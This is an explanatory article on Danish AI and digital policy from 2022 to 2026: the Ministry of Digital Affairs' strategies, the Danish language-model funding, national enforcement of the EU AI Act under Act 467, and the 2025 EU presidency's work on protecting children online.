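# Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs and Danish AI policy, 2022 to 2026

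## The ministry and its AI strategy

Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Digitaliseringsministeriet) was the government department for digital policy from 15 December 2022 until 3 June 2026. It was responsible for the digital systems Danes use to deal with the state, support for businesses that wanted to digitise, and the national strategy for artificial intelligence. Before 2022, several ministries handled these tasks. They now belong to the Ministry of Research, Education and Digital Affairs, whose minister is Christina Egelund.

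The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) did most of the practical work. It ran and still runs the country's public digital infrastructure, including the login system MitID, the official mailbox Digital Post and the citizens' portal borger.dk. The agency existed before the ministry and has continued since the ministry ceased to exist.

### Parts from four ministries

A Danish prime minister can create or close a ministry without a vote in the Folketing, the parliament. The monarch divides the government's business among the ministers by royal resolution, on the prime minister's recommendation. Mette Frederiksen used this power when she formed a new coalition in December 2022. *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2023), an order from the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet), lists the responsibilities that moved between ministers.

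The Ministry of Digital Affairs took over digital policy, government IT and the Agency for Digital Government from the Ministry of Finance. The Ministry of Business handed over its work on digitalising firms, including a grant scheme for small companies, and the related EU files on data. Statistics Denmark came from the Ministry of the Interior, and the gender equality department came from the Ministry of Transport, which is why the new ministry's first English name was the Ministry of Digital Government and Gender Equality. The Ministry of Finance kept the state's IT council, which reviews government IT projects.

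Marie Bjerre became the first minister. Finansministeriet's *Finanslov for finansåret 2023* (2023), the budget for the ministry's first year, states in its notes that the ministry's official purpose was to secure efficient digital growth in business and the public sector and good conditions for IT development. The ministry received DKK 1,254.6 million net, which was its gross spending of DKK 1,592.1 million minus its income. It had 1,021 full-time posts, more than half of them (551) at Statistics Denmark, which by law has wide professional independence from the minister. The agency had 273, plus 109 on projects it shared with local government, and the minister's own department had 88.

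Nearly all of this money and staff came from other ministries. The exception was the department, which cost DKK 55.6 million, compared with the DKK 26.2 million the previous government had planned. Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Præsentation af § 25 på FFL23* (2023) attributes the extra DKK 29.4 million mainly to the creation of the ministry. This increase is about the closest available estimate of the yearly cost of having a separate digital minister.

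AI was initially a small part of the agency's ordinary budget. It came under "data and technology", which also covered data sharing and cloud services and had DKK 18 million of the DKK 306.6 million total. The minister also had limited control over the larger sums. The state and the municipalities each pay 40 per cent of the basic running costs of the shared infrastructure, and the five regions, which run the hospitals, pay the remaining 20 per cent. The three sides settle the terms in their annual budget agreements.

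### Three ministers and a closure

Caroline Stage Olsen replaced Bjerre on 29 August 2024. In the same reshuffle, responsibility for gender equality moved to the environment ministry, and the digital ministry shortened its name to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. On 20 January 2026 Christina Egelund, already minister for higher education and science, also became acting digital minister, although Stage Olsen formally kept the post.

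A general election followed in March. Frederiksen's government resigned on 25 March and stayed on as a caretaker for ten weeks while the parties negotiated. A resolution of 3 June closed the ministry, moved all its business to the Ministry of Higher Education and Science, and gave that ministry its present name (Statsministeriet, 2026). Egelund, who had been acting minister for digital affairs since January, took the combined post.

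For bills still before parliament, the election mattered more than the closure. Under section 41 of the constitution, any bill that the Folketing has not finally passed lapses at an election or at the end of the parliamentary year. A new government may reintroduce the same text, but the readings start from the beginning.

That rule does not apply to EU regulations, including the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the most important law on AI in Denmark. The Act binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, though each state must still pass legislation that names its supervisors and gives them powers. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It classes a system as "high-risk" if its use is on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring, and providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and make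 human oversight possible. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law that the European Commission presented in November 2025, includes a delay to them. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government is responsible for much of the supervision.

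### Four strategies in seven years

Denmark's finance and business ministries published the country's first AI strategy in 2019, before it had a digital ministry. The strategy's themes were ethics, research, business growth and better public services. Its most visible product was a series of "signature projects", trials of AI in municipalities and regions. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country review based on a 2024 survey, lists trials in health, social welfare, employment, climate and case handling across sectors. A joint investment fund for new technologies and digital welfare ran alongside the strategy, with a budget of DKK 60.5 million in 2022. The fund then expired, as the state and local government had agreed, so the new ministry inherited the trials without the money to spread them.

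The ministry's own contribution began with a general digitalisation strategy, which all parties in the Folketing backed. The Agency for Digital Government's *Danish strategies for artificial intelligence* gives its funding as DKK 740 million for 2024 to 2027. According to Digitaliseringsministeriet (2024), in a reply to a member of parliament, the political agreement of 8 February 2024 reserved DKK 61 million of new money for a "strategic initiative" on AI over the four years, or about eight per cent of the total.

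By the time the ministry published the initiative later that year, other agreements had added to its funding, which the OECD puts at DKK 133.1 million in total. Its three principles were respect for fundamental rights and Danish values, competitive companies, and an ambition to lead the world in public-sector use of AI. The initiative contained four projects. One was a research and advice centre on AI in society, with DKK 20.7 million and a further DKK 30 million from the national research reserve. Two concerned the Danish language. The fourth was the Digital Taskforce for Artificial Intelligence, which the government formed with KL, the association of municipalities, and Danske Regioner, the association of regions.

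The ministry wrote the national AI strategy but never held most of the money Denmark was putting into AI. Denmark's AI supercomputer, Gefion, cost DKK 700 million, of which the Novo Nordisk Foundation paid about 600 million and the state's export and investment fund 100 million. An AI research centre at the University of Copenhagen, which is outside the ministry's remit, has DKK 352 million up to 2034.

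The Taskforce was meant to drive large-scale use of AI in public services. It had to choose solutions worth copying across the country and deal with obstacles to their adoption, including unclear or outdated law. In a written answer that Folketinget (2025) published, the minister explained that the government, KL and Danske Regioner had agreed to find money for the Taskforce and its chosen solutions in their ongoing budget negotiations. The cost is therefore hard to state as one number, and every large rollout depends on the next year's negotiations.

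In June 2025 the Taskforce for Kunstig Intelligens delivered its vision, *Mere tid til det vigtige* ("More time for what matters"). It set three goals: an efficient and innovative public sector, easier and more personal contact with citizens, and stronger professional work on core tasks. The figure of 30,000 posts, which later became government policy, comes from this report.

The last of the strategies, *Sammen griber vi de digitale muligheder*, by the government, Local Government Denmark (KL) and Danish Regions, covers all public digitalisation from 2026 to 2029. It has four focus areas: user-friendly services, responsible use of new technology, shared technical foundations, and European digital sovereignty. The area on new technology has a single initiative, an AI-based digital assistant that could answer citizens' questions across the whole public sector, so that people would not need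 to know which authority handles what. As groundwork, the parties undertook to study its potential and to develop and test a common architecture, principles and standards for it. A year later, the new government was still promising to draw up a plan for digital assistants.

Ministers liked to cite the share of companies using AI. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling* (2026), the annual report that Egelund signed as acting minister, puts it at 42 per cent for 2025, up from 28 per cent the year before and the highest in the EU. The rise is impressive but weak evidence for the strategy, because the strategy's largest ambition was for the public sector, which the figure does not cover, and companies everywhere were taking up commercial chatbots in those years. *Minianalyse AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), from the Danish think tank Mandag Morgen, adds that many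 firms use AI for text, marketing or administration, and that they may get more digital noise and no free time if they merely add it to existing meetings and reporting requirements.

### Teaching models Danish

The language projects are the clearest example of how the strategy worked in practice, because the ministry paid for something the market might not have supplied.

A language model learns by predicting text, and its ability in a language grows roughly in proportion to how much varied text in that language it is trained on. About six million people speak Danish. The open web has far less Danish than English, and a developer in California has little commercial reason to look for more. A model trained mostly on English can still write fluent Danish, since much of what it learns carries over. But it tends to lack local knowledge that a caseworker would need it to get right, such as how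 a municipality decides a benefit claim, what a legal term means in Danish law, or which register suits a letter to a pensioner.

The ministry gave DKK 30.7 million to Danish Foundation Models, a collaboration between the Alexandra Institute, a non-profit technology institute, and the universities of Aarhus, Copenhagen and Southern Denmark. The ministry did not try to build a rival to the large American models. In the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*, the partners argue that a small country should pool its resources and solve well-defined tasks. DKK 20.7 million pays for a platform from 2024 to 2027, and DKK 10 million from the research reserve pays for work on generative models. Researchers use the platform to train models, adapt existing ones to Danish, and test them on benchmarks for Danish language and culture. They keep costs down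 by using the universities' existing supercomputers. Authorities and companies can use the results free of charge, including for commercial purposes.

The text comes mainly from public institutions and from Dansk Sprogmodel Konsortium, a group of companies, associations and public bodies. Under a separate DKK 21.1 million project, the National Archives, the Royal Danish Library and the Folketing are to release text that anyone may use through the state's language technology site, sprogteknologi.dk. The consortium's members commit to sharing datasets with Danish Foundation Models on a continuing basis and to reporting how they use the models. The business association Dansk Erhverv, the Alexandra Institute and IBM Denmark lead the consortium, which had nearly 40 members when the engineers' union IDA joined, as Elektronikfokus' *IDA bliver partner i dansk AI-sprogmodel* reported.

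The partners have so far released Danish Dynaword, a growing text collection that contains only openly licensed material, and an open base model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model is small by commercial standards and, like any base model, needs further training before it can do office work.

Copyright is the first limit on the data, because publishers and authors own the best modern Danish prose, which is in newspapers, novels and textbooks. EU law lets research organisations analyse works to which they have lawful access, and lets commercial developers do so unless the rights holder opts out, but neither rule lets a project republish the text as open data. Danish Foundation Models wants to document its sources and let others reproduce its work, so it needs licences, whereas a secretive company might use the text without them and risk a lawsuit.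 IDA's chair, Laura Klitgaard, said it joined because nobody can inspect the data behind the popular tools, which raises questions of copyright and misinformation.

The 2024 initiative therefore included money to explore buying copyrighted text for free use, though not enough to buy much of Denmark's literature. The exact amount is unclear. The OECD gives the extra sum for acquiring data as DKK 10 million but converts it to EUR 4.02 million, the figure it gives for DKK 30 million elsewhere in the same review. The larger sum is probably right, because with it the centre and the two language projects add up to DKK 132.5 million, almost exactly the official total. If so, almost none of that total was for the Taskforce.

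Privacy law restricts the use of the public sources. Archives contain many letters and case files about named people, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text word for word. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an institution needs a legal basis to reuse such material. Removing names from old documents is slow, and software does it imperfectly. Parliamentary debates are easy to release, but the everyday correspondence between citizens and authorities, which would be the most useful for training a model on casework, is the hardest. Desmond Elliott of the University of Copenhagen, one of the project's leaders, welcomed the aim of complying with both the GDPR and the AI Act, and expected that preparing the data would take a great deal of work.

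### The 2026 programme and the 30,000 posts

The four parties that took office in June 2026 (Social Democrats, Socialist People's Party, Moderates and Social Liberals) gave AI its own chapter in their joint programme (Regeringen, 2026). Much of the chapter continues the ministry's work. The Taskforce's large projects will go on, and the government plans to add supercomputing capacity together with private foundations. It also wants to help develop European language models, which would ease the problem of scale that any purely Danish project faces.

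Two proposals go further. One, an AI acceleration fund, would finance and support the rollout of selected solutions in the public sector. It is meant to address an old weakness of the signature projects, that a successful trial in one municipality does not spread by itself. The parties named no amount, so it is not yet clear whether the fund will be large enough to matter.

The other is a general legal basis for public bodies to use AI. An authority normally needs a basis in law to process personal data, and today its lawyers must look for one in the legislation for each field, much of which parliament wrote without AI in mind. Two municipalities can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. A general provision would settle the data protection question for many ordinary uses at once, but if it were broad enough to cover everything, citizens could learn little from it about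 what will happen to their data. It also could not override the AI Act or the GDPR's stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health records.

The government expects a massive push on AI to free up work equal to at least 30,000 full-time posts across the public sector, so that employees have time for other tasks. The programme gives no date for this. The Taskforce had given a figure of 50 million hours. That comes to about 1,670 hours per post, a normal working year, so the two figures are the same estimate in different units.

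The published support for the 30,000 figure is thin. *Staten taler om at fjerne 30.000 årsværk*, a commentary on Copenhagen Business School's website that gives the deadline as 2035, objects that the Taskforce left it unclear how it arrived at the figure and that probably nobody will ever be able to measure whether the target is met. The second objection is serious because the freed time is supposed to stay in the public sector. If a nurse spends less time on records and more with patients, the payroll does not change. Only careful studies of how employees spend their days, before and after, could show the gain.

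The nearest thing to an independent estimate comes from the employers' confederation, Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening. Its *En velfungerende offentlig sektor med kunstig intelligens* reports a Boston Consulting Group calculation that generative AI could raise public-sector productivity by 12 per cent towards 2040, or about 6,000 full-time posts a year on average. If those gains accumulate, as they presumably do, the government's figure of 30,000 posts is about five years' worth and looks cautious. But the consultancy was working for a client that favours a leaner public sector, and it modelled what the technology could do rather than measuring time that any Danish authority has saved.

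It is also unclear whether the 30,000 is a gross or a net figure. In April 2025, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party asked the minister whether the government's estimates would allow for the staff and money needed to introduce and run the systems, and for the many changes in law, some of them to rules that derive from the EU. In June she asked how the 50 million hours would enter public budgets, and whether the government meant to book savings before anyone had shown they were possible. The reply (Folketinget, 2025) referred to the government's wish to free resources and improve services, and to the budget agreements with local government. Bech-Nielsen has since joined the government that adopted the figure, as minister for public security and preparedness. Her second question matters more in practice, because if the state counts the hours in advance and they do not appear,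 municipalities and regions will have to make up the difference from ordinary services.

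## How Denmark enforces the AI Act

Denmark first named its AI Act supervisors and set penalties in Act 467 of 14 May 2025, a thirteen-section law that deals almost entirely with the uses of AI that the EU bans. The ministry drafted a broader replacement that would also have covered high-risk systems, but the 2026 election came before it could become law.

### The negotiations and the justice opt-out

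Denmark entered the negotiations on the AI Act wanting light, common European rules. In October 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act, Denmark and thirteen other member states warned against burdensome requirements in a position paper and asked for a narrow high-risk category. EU governments agreed on their common position on 6 December 2022, nine days before the ministry was created. The ministry therefore took part only in the final year of negotiations with the European Parliament, which ended in December 2023.

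The clearest Danish mark on the final text comes from a much older arrangement. Denmark has had an opt-out from EU justice policy since the 1990s, and in a 2015 referendum its voters declined to loosen it. Most of the AI Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the single market, and those parts bind Denmark like any other member. A few rules rest instead on the treaty article on personal data, and the opt-out exempts Denmark from such rules where they concern police work and criminal justice. Recital 41, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, lists them. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the bill that became Act 467, repeats the list in its notes. The following do not bind Danish police:

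- the ban on live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, in Article 5(1)(h), together with the conditions attached to its exceptions
- the duty in Article 26(10) to seek approval before using AI to identify a suspect in recorded footage
- the ban on predicting from a person's profile or personality that he or she will commit a crime, in Article 5(1)(d)
- the ban on using biometric data to infer things like race or religion, in Article 5(1)(g), where police or prosecutors do it in criminal cases.

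Danish police must still follow Danish law on personal data, and the AI Act's general requirements for high-risk police systems will also bind them because those requirements rest on the single-market power. But only the Folketing can decide whether officers may scan a crowd for a wanted face. According to the ministry's consultation memo, *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024), the Ministry of Justice, which is also responsible for the police, assesses which systems the opt-out covers.

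### Three supervisors

The minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, introduced the bill on 26 February 2025, and it met little political resistance. The parliamentary committee's report, Udvalget for Digitalisering og It's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), recommended the bill with two corrections of wording and no dissent. The resulting law, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), took effect on 2 August 2025 but does not apply in Greenland or the Faroe Islands.

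The Act divides enforcement of the bans between the Agency for Digital Government and the Danish Data Protection Agency (Datatilsynet), the independent authority that supervises the use of personal data.

| Article 5(1) | What the ban covers | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Influencing people through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Agency for Digital Government |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Agency for Digital Government |
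| (c) | Social scoring that leads to harmful or unfavourable treatment | Agency for Digital Government |
| (d) | Predicting crime from profiling or personality traits | Data Protection Agency |
| (e) | Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras | Agency for Digital Government |
| (f) | Inferring emotions in workplaces and schools | Agency for Digital Government |
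| (g) | Inferring race, political views, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Data Protection Agency |

Several of the bans have conditions or exceptions. Manipulation, for example, is banned only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and emotion recognition remains legal for medical or safety reasons. Act 467 stops at letter (g) because letter (h) does not apply in Denmark under the country's opt-out. The opt-out also removes much of what the Data Protection Agency would otherwise enforce, since crime prediction would mostly be done by police.

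The third supervisor, the Court Administration (Domstolsstyrelsen), oversees the courts' administrative use of AI. When a court uses AI in its judicial work, that court rules on whether the use is lawful, and the parties have four weeks to appeal. The ministry's first draft, *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, named only the other two authorities. The Court Administration objected that an outside agency could not supervise judges without breaching their constitutional independence, and the ministry revised the draft.

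The Agency for Digital Government is also the contact point for the Commission and other member states, and it approves the private bodies that will test and certify certain high-risk systems.

### What happens to an employer that reads emotions

For example, a call centre might buy software that watches its staff through their webcams and gives each of them a mood score. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans this, so the Agency for Digital Government would handle the case. It could act against both the employer using the system and the company that sold it.

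The agency would normally begin by demanding information. Under section 5 it can require whatever it needs for its supervision, including technical specifications, access to the software, and details of who supplied the software and who else uses it. The people a system is used on have no duty to provide information, so the agency cannot compel the call centre's staff to give evidence.

The duty to answer also ends once the agency has a concrete suspicion that the documents would reveal an offence. Using a banned system is a criminal offence in Denmark, and nobody has to incriminate themselves, so the agency can then no longer demand the documents and has to leave the matter to the police.

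Section 6 lets the agency's staff enter any business premises, but not private homes, at any time without a court order, provided they show identification. The bill's notes add conditions that are not in the Act. The agency should first try to get the information in writing, unless that would defeat the purpose, and it may arrive unannounced only where evidence might otherwise disappear. Staff can examine the system on the spot, and Digitaliseringsministeriet gives the example of checking data sets and algorithms to see whether a system recognises emotions. They may bring independent experts, though not anyone who works for a competitor, and the police can force entry if necessary.

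The conditions for an unannounced visit are in some tension with the rule on self-incrimination. According to the notes, the agency might make such a visit when it presumes, perhaps from press coverage, that a company keeps proof of a deliberate breach. That presumption is close to the suspicion that ends the company's duty to cooperate, and the courts will probably have to decide when one becomes the other.

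While it investigates, the agency can temporarily forbid anyone to supply or market the software. This requires a presumed danger, not just a formal defect, and the restriction may last only as long as the investigation requires. An order to comply with the ban matters more to the employer, and in practice means switching the system off. The agency may also publish its decision and name the company, but only after weighing the public interest against the damage. Because publication is optional, the public record may never fully show how often the authorities act.

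### Fines through the criminal courts

In most of the EU, an authority can fine a company directly. Denmark generally leaves fines to the criminal courts, which the AI Act permits. The agency would report the call centre to the police, with its assessment of the breach and a suitable fine. If prosecutors brought charges, a court would decide guilt and the amount of the fine.

The EU sets the maximum fines. For a banned use, the maximum is EUR 35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. If the call centre has a turnover of EUR 20 million, its maximum fine is therefore EUR 1.4 million. For giving an authority misleading information, the maximum is EUR 7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. Within these limits, the court considers factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach,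 what the company gained, and whether it reported itself.

Obstruction is also an offence. Examples in the notes include refusing to hand over passwords, encrypting everything, and blocking the entrance. The state has five years to prosecute any of these offences, instead of the usual two, because the ministry expected large and complicated cases.

Section 11 lets the minister, after negotiating with the justice minister, allow the authorities to issue fixed-penalty notices to offenders who admit guilt and agree to pay. The notices are only for obvious, uniform cases in which the level of the fine is already settled. A new law has no settled level, and the ministry told the business associations that the authorities could not use the notices until practice had developed.

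The rules are much weaker against the public sector, the main focus of Denmark's AI strategy. Under the Danish criminal code, the state and municipalities face fines only for activities comparable to those of a private business, not for exercising public authority. If a municipality used a banned scoring system to decide who receives a benefit, the agency could order it to stop, but no court could fine it. Only the responsible individuals could face punishment. Danish data protection law, by contrast, allows fines against public authorities.

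### Can the agency be independent?

Sixteen organisations commented on the draft in November 2024, and several of them doubted that the Agency for Digital Government was the right supervisor. The agency belongs to a ministry whose minister's job was to spread the use of AI. The Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), which advises the government, wanted the Data Protection Agency to do all the supervision. The law firms' association, Danske Advokater, would have accepted the Agency for Digital Government if it had the same kind of independence as the Data Protection Agency. The Danish Institute for Human Rights pointed out that an agency remains subordinate to its ministry, whatever the law says about individual cases.

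The ministry replied that the AI Act requires only "functional" independence. The government may not instruct the agency on individual cases, its priorities or its guidance, and no superior authority can overturn its decisions. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also requires, among other things, that a supervisor choose and control its own staff. The ministry also placed the work in an office that already supervised independently under other EU laws.

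This is probably a correct reading of the AI Act, but it answers only part of the objection. The Data Ethics Council was also worried about indirect pressure, and a ban on instructions does little to prevent that when the same ministry controls the agency's budget and its managers' careers. A more practical problem is that the agency could end up supervising its own product, because it operates the state's digital infrastructure and is therefore a natural candidate to build the planned AI assistant for citizens.

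Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen asked the minister whether other EU countries had given the task to agencies of this kind. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 18. marts 2025* (2025), the minister answered that most planned to use existing authorities, including agencies, although only Malta had made a final decision. The minister did not say whether those agencies were also responsible for promoting AI.

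Because of the same concern for independence, companies cannot appeal a decision and can challenge it only in court. The Data Ethics Council thought the courts slow and short of technical expertise, and the insurers' association, F&P, proposed an appeals board. The ministry replied that a superior authority must not be able to change the agency's decisions. This is a good argument against appeals to the minister, but not obviously one against an independent board.

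### Overlapping authorities

The other common complaint was that responsibilities were unclear. The first draft did not say which bans each authority would supervise, and even the Data Protection Agency asked what its task would be. The ministry then specified each authority's bans in the bill, identifying them by their letters in the AI Act. It refused to add legal rules on coordination, saying the authorities could settle this between themselves.

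The division by letter is clear enough under the AI Act alone. But the call centre's software also processes personal data, so the Data Protection Agency could open its own GDPR case against the employer while the Agency for Digital Government enforces the ban.

Almost everyone who complained about this wanted a single supervisor, but they disagreed about which one. The Data Ethics Council preferred the Data Protection Agency because it trusted that agency's independence. A year later, in KL's *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the municipalities asked for the Agency for Digital Government to handle all supervision of their own use of AI. That agency also helps authorities adopt AI, which worried the council but appealed to the municipalities. They said that legal uncertainty had already slowed several projects, and they wanted a supervisor that would show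 them how to use the technology lawfully instead of listing what they may not do.

Business groups also objected to inspections without a court order. Dansk Industri, the largest of them, argued that section 72 of the constitution required one. That section lets parliament make exceptions by statute, so the better question is whether this exception is justified. The ministry mainly argued that, under EU market surveillance rules, authorities are already expected to be able to make unannounced inspections. It also claimed that a court order would be a mere formality because the inspections are necessary, but this argument is weak because a judge would examine whether they are necessary.

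The trade union confederation Fagbevægelsens Hovedorganisation noted that the ban on using AI to read employees' emotions applied from 2 February 2025, but that Denmark had no supervisor or penalties until 2 August. The ministry answered that the AI Act set both dates and that anyone affected could go to court in the meantime.

### The regulatory sandbox

The Data Protection Agency and the Agency for Digital Government also run a regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2024. They select AI projects still under development and give participants free advice on complying with the GDPR and the AI Act. The sandbox does not suspend any rules, but participants get early answers from the authorities that might later investigate them.

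The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. Besides giving advice, the authority must agree on a plan with the company and, at the end, give it a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are also protected from administrative fines. Act 467 contains nothing about sandboxes. This matters most for the protection from fines, because in Denmark the courts impose them, and a Danish provision would make clear that the protection binds prosecutors and judges too. The existing scheme goes some way towards meeting the requirement, but it may not meet it in full.

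### The bill on high-risk systems

Act 467 was meant to be temporary. When Stage Olsen introduced it, she announced a further bill for the following parliamentary year (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). The agency sent out a draft on 16 September 2025. The new law would repeal Act 467, carry over its rules on banned uses, and add rules on high-risk systems and transparency, according to the covering letter (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, 2025). It was to take effect on 2 August 2026.

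The draft did not settle who would supervise certain high-risk uses, including those in education, employment and access to public benefits. KL warned that this could lead to inconsistent practice. Banks and insurers had raised a similar point the year before, because they expected the Financial Supervisory Authority (Finanstilsynet) to supervise them but the bill did not mention it.

The regions supported the draft but had doubts about its fairness. Danske Regioner (2025) feared that some companies would accept a fixed penalty just to end a case, and that the authorities would then treat those cases as precedents against companies that wanted a trial. The regions also worried that officials could conceal their identity, and asked how a Danish authority could inspect the code of a system made abroad. That question matters because their hospitals will buy many systems from foreign suppliers.

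Statsministeriet's *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026) shows that on 3 February 2026 the government still planned to introduce the bill in the second half of that month. The March election left no time to pass it, and any bill pending in the Folketing lapsed. The new government does not appear to have replaced it before the planned start date. Act 467 was still in force in mid-July 2026, by then under the Ministry of Research, Education and Digital Affairs.

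The same list contains another AI bill, unrelated to supervision of the AI Act. It concerned public bodies' use of personal data to develop and run AI systems, and the agency published it in late February, as University of Copenhagen's *New bill* (2026) noted. The new government's programme includes a general legal basis for public-sector AI, which looks like a continuation of the same idea.

The delay does little harm for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Denmark has time to name the supervisors, although companies preparing now would like to know whom to ask.

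From 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with a machine, but Act 467 provides no fine for breaking this transparency duty. The EU's amendments also create new bans on manipulated AI content, according to Dansk Industri's *AI-omnibus*. Act 467 punishes only breaches of letters (a) to (g), so if the new bans fall outside those letters, Danish courts cannot fine anyone for breaking them until the Folketing changes the law.

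## The 2025 EU presidency

From 1 July to 31 December 2025, Denmark chaired the Council of the EU, in which ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt European laws. The chair rotates every six months, and Denmark held it after Poland and before Cyprus. The ministry handled most of the digital files. It focused on protecting children online and simplifying EU digital law, and in practice simplification came to mean a delay to the AI Act.

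### What the chair could and could not do

National officials and ambassadors do most of the Council's work before the ministers meet. Working parties of officials go through each proposal, and the member states' ambassadors then settle what they can. The presidency chairs these meetings and so decides how much time a proposal gets. It also circulates the questions for discussion and drafts the compromise texts. Once the governments have a common position, the presidency negotiates with the European Parliament on their behalf.

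But only the Commission can propose an EU law, and the country holding the presidency has no extra vote. Other governments also expect it to treat them fairly when they disagree with it.

*A strong Europe in a changing world* (2025), the Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU's six-month programme, reflects these limits. Its digital priorities began with children's exposure to harmful content and addictive algorithms, their screen time and the harvesting of their data. Digital competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, came next. Denmark planned to follow up on the Commission's simplification package, begin talks on a European Business Wallet for exchanging company data with authorities, and be ready for new laws on telecoms networks and cybersecurity. The Commission had not yet presented any of these proposals when the presidency began.

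Digitaliseringsministeriet later named the same two themes, competitiveness with sovereignty and a safe digital life for children, as central to its presidency work.

The ministry could itself initiate a set of Council conclusions, a political statement without legal force. Stage Olsen told the Folketing that she wanted to use them to send the Commission a clear signal to aim higher on simplification. Ministers adopted the conclusions on 5 December. According to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025), the ministers found the EU off track for its 2030 digital targets and asked the Commission to consider revising them. The Commission had published its simplification package by then, so the conclusions can have had little effect on it.

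### The Jutland Declaration

The digital ministers met informally in Horsens, Jutland, on 9 and 10 October 2025, and most of them signed *The Jutland Declaration* (Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2025), which Denmark had prepared. The signatories see a need to require effective, privacy-preserving age verification on social media and other services that pose a significant risk to minors. They also want action against infinite scroll, autoplay, "streaks" that reward daily use, and notifications about missing out, as well as better regulation of some loot boxes and other paid features in games.

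The declaration is not binding, and most of it describes what the EU ought to do. The governments' clearest promise about their own conduct is to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content and other risks, though they were already required to do so. They promise even less on a minimum age, saying only that assessments of a "digital majority age" could help show when children should have access to social media. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *European ministers support Danish declaration on better protection of children online* (2025) presents the declaration more boldly, as highlighting the need for a clear European legal requirement to verify age.

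Twenty-seven countries signed the statement, comprising 25 EU members plus Norway and Iceland, which are not in the EU. Estonia and Belgium were the only EU members that did not sign, according to MLex's *25 EU countries back Danish statement on stronger protection for children online* (2025).

In Belgium the opposition came from the Flemish media minister, Cieltje Van Achter, who called the measures "disproportionate", according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium declines to sign EU declaration on online child protection*. Belgium's language communities control media policy, so the country could hardly sign over her objection. Estonia disagreed with the whole approach. According to Readit's *Estonia is the rare EU country opposing bans on children's social media*, it argued that age bans are unenforceable because children will get round them, and that governments should enforce the GDPR against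 platforms and teach digital skills.

Privacy was the other main worry. Keeping children out requires checking adults' ages too, and The European Conservative's *EU Ministers Agree on Tighter Control Over the Internet* warned of overreach. The ministers responded by pointing to the EU's planned age verification apps and digital identity wallet, which would let users prove their age once and then show websites only that they are old enough. This is a good answer to the fear that platforms will collect copies of passports, but it does less for people who object to needing official proof of anything before they can speak online.

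On effectiveness, the signatories compared the internet with shops, where age checks are normal. Digitaliseringsministeriet estimates that five large platforms showed Danish children aged 8 to 17 advertising worth DKK 327 million in 2024, including DKK 79 million for children aged 8 to 12, although the platforms' usual minimum age is 13. The figures support both Estonia's argument that an age limit does little by itself and Denmark's view that asking users to type in a birthday does not work. Limits on addictive design would still help, because they protect even children who have lied about their age.

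Denmark wanted to go further than its partners, but its plan to keep children under 15 off social media did not win full backing, as CADE's *EU nations back Danish plan to strengthen child protection online* noted. Agence Europe's *EU27 agree on principle of protecting minors online but not on method* reported that governments were far from agreeing on any minimum age. The presidency had hoped at least to build momentum for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law that would address addictive and deceptive design.

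In Denmark, the government and a majority in the Folketing agreed in November 2025 on an age limit of 15, but parents could give their children access from 13. The coalition that took office in June 2026 promised to introduce the limit but remove the parental exemption (Regeringen, 2026). It also wants a common European age limit and a ban on addictive design.

European action matters because Denmark cannot easily enforce an age limit alone. The Digital Services Act gives the main powers over the largest platforms to the European Commission and the country where a platform has its EU headquarters, usually Ireland. Denmark can set the age in law, but its authorities would depend on others to act against a company that ignored it.

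### Calls to stop the clock

The declaration called for new rules even though Stage Olsen wanted fewer rules overall. It describes the protection of minors as an exceptional need within a general effort to simplify. Stage Olsen also wanted to postpone AI Act duties that had not yet taken effect, which supporters called "stopping the clock".

The argument rested on technical standards, which were running at least a year late. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as suitable data and effective human oversight, are broad. European standards bodies turn them into procedures that companies can follow, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

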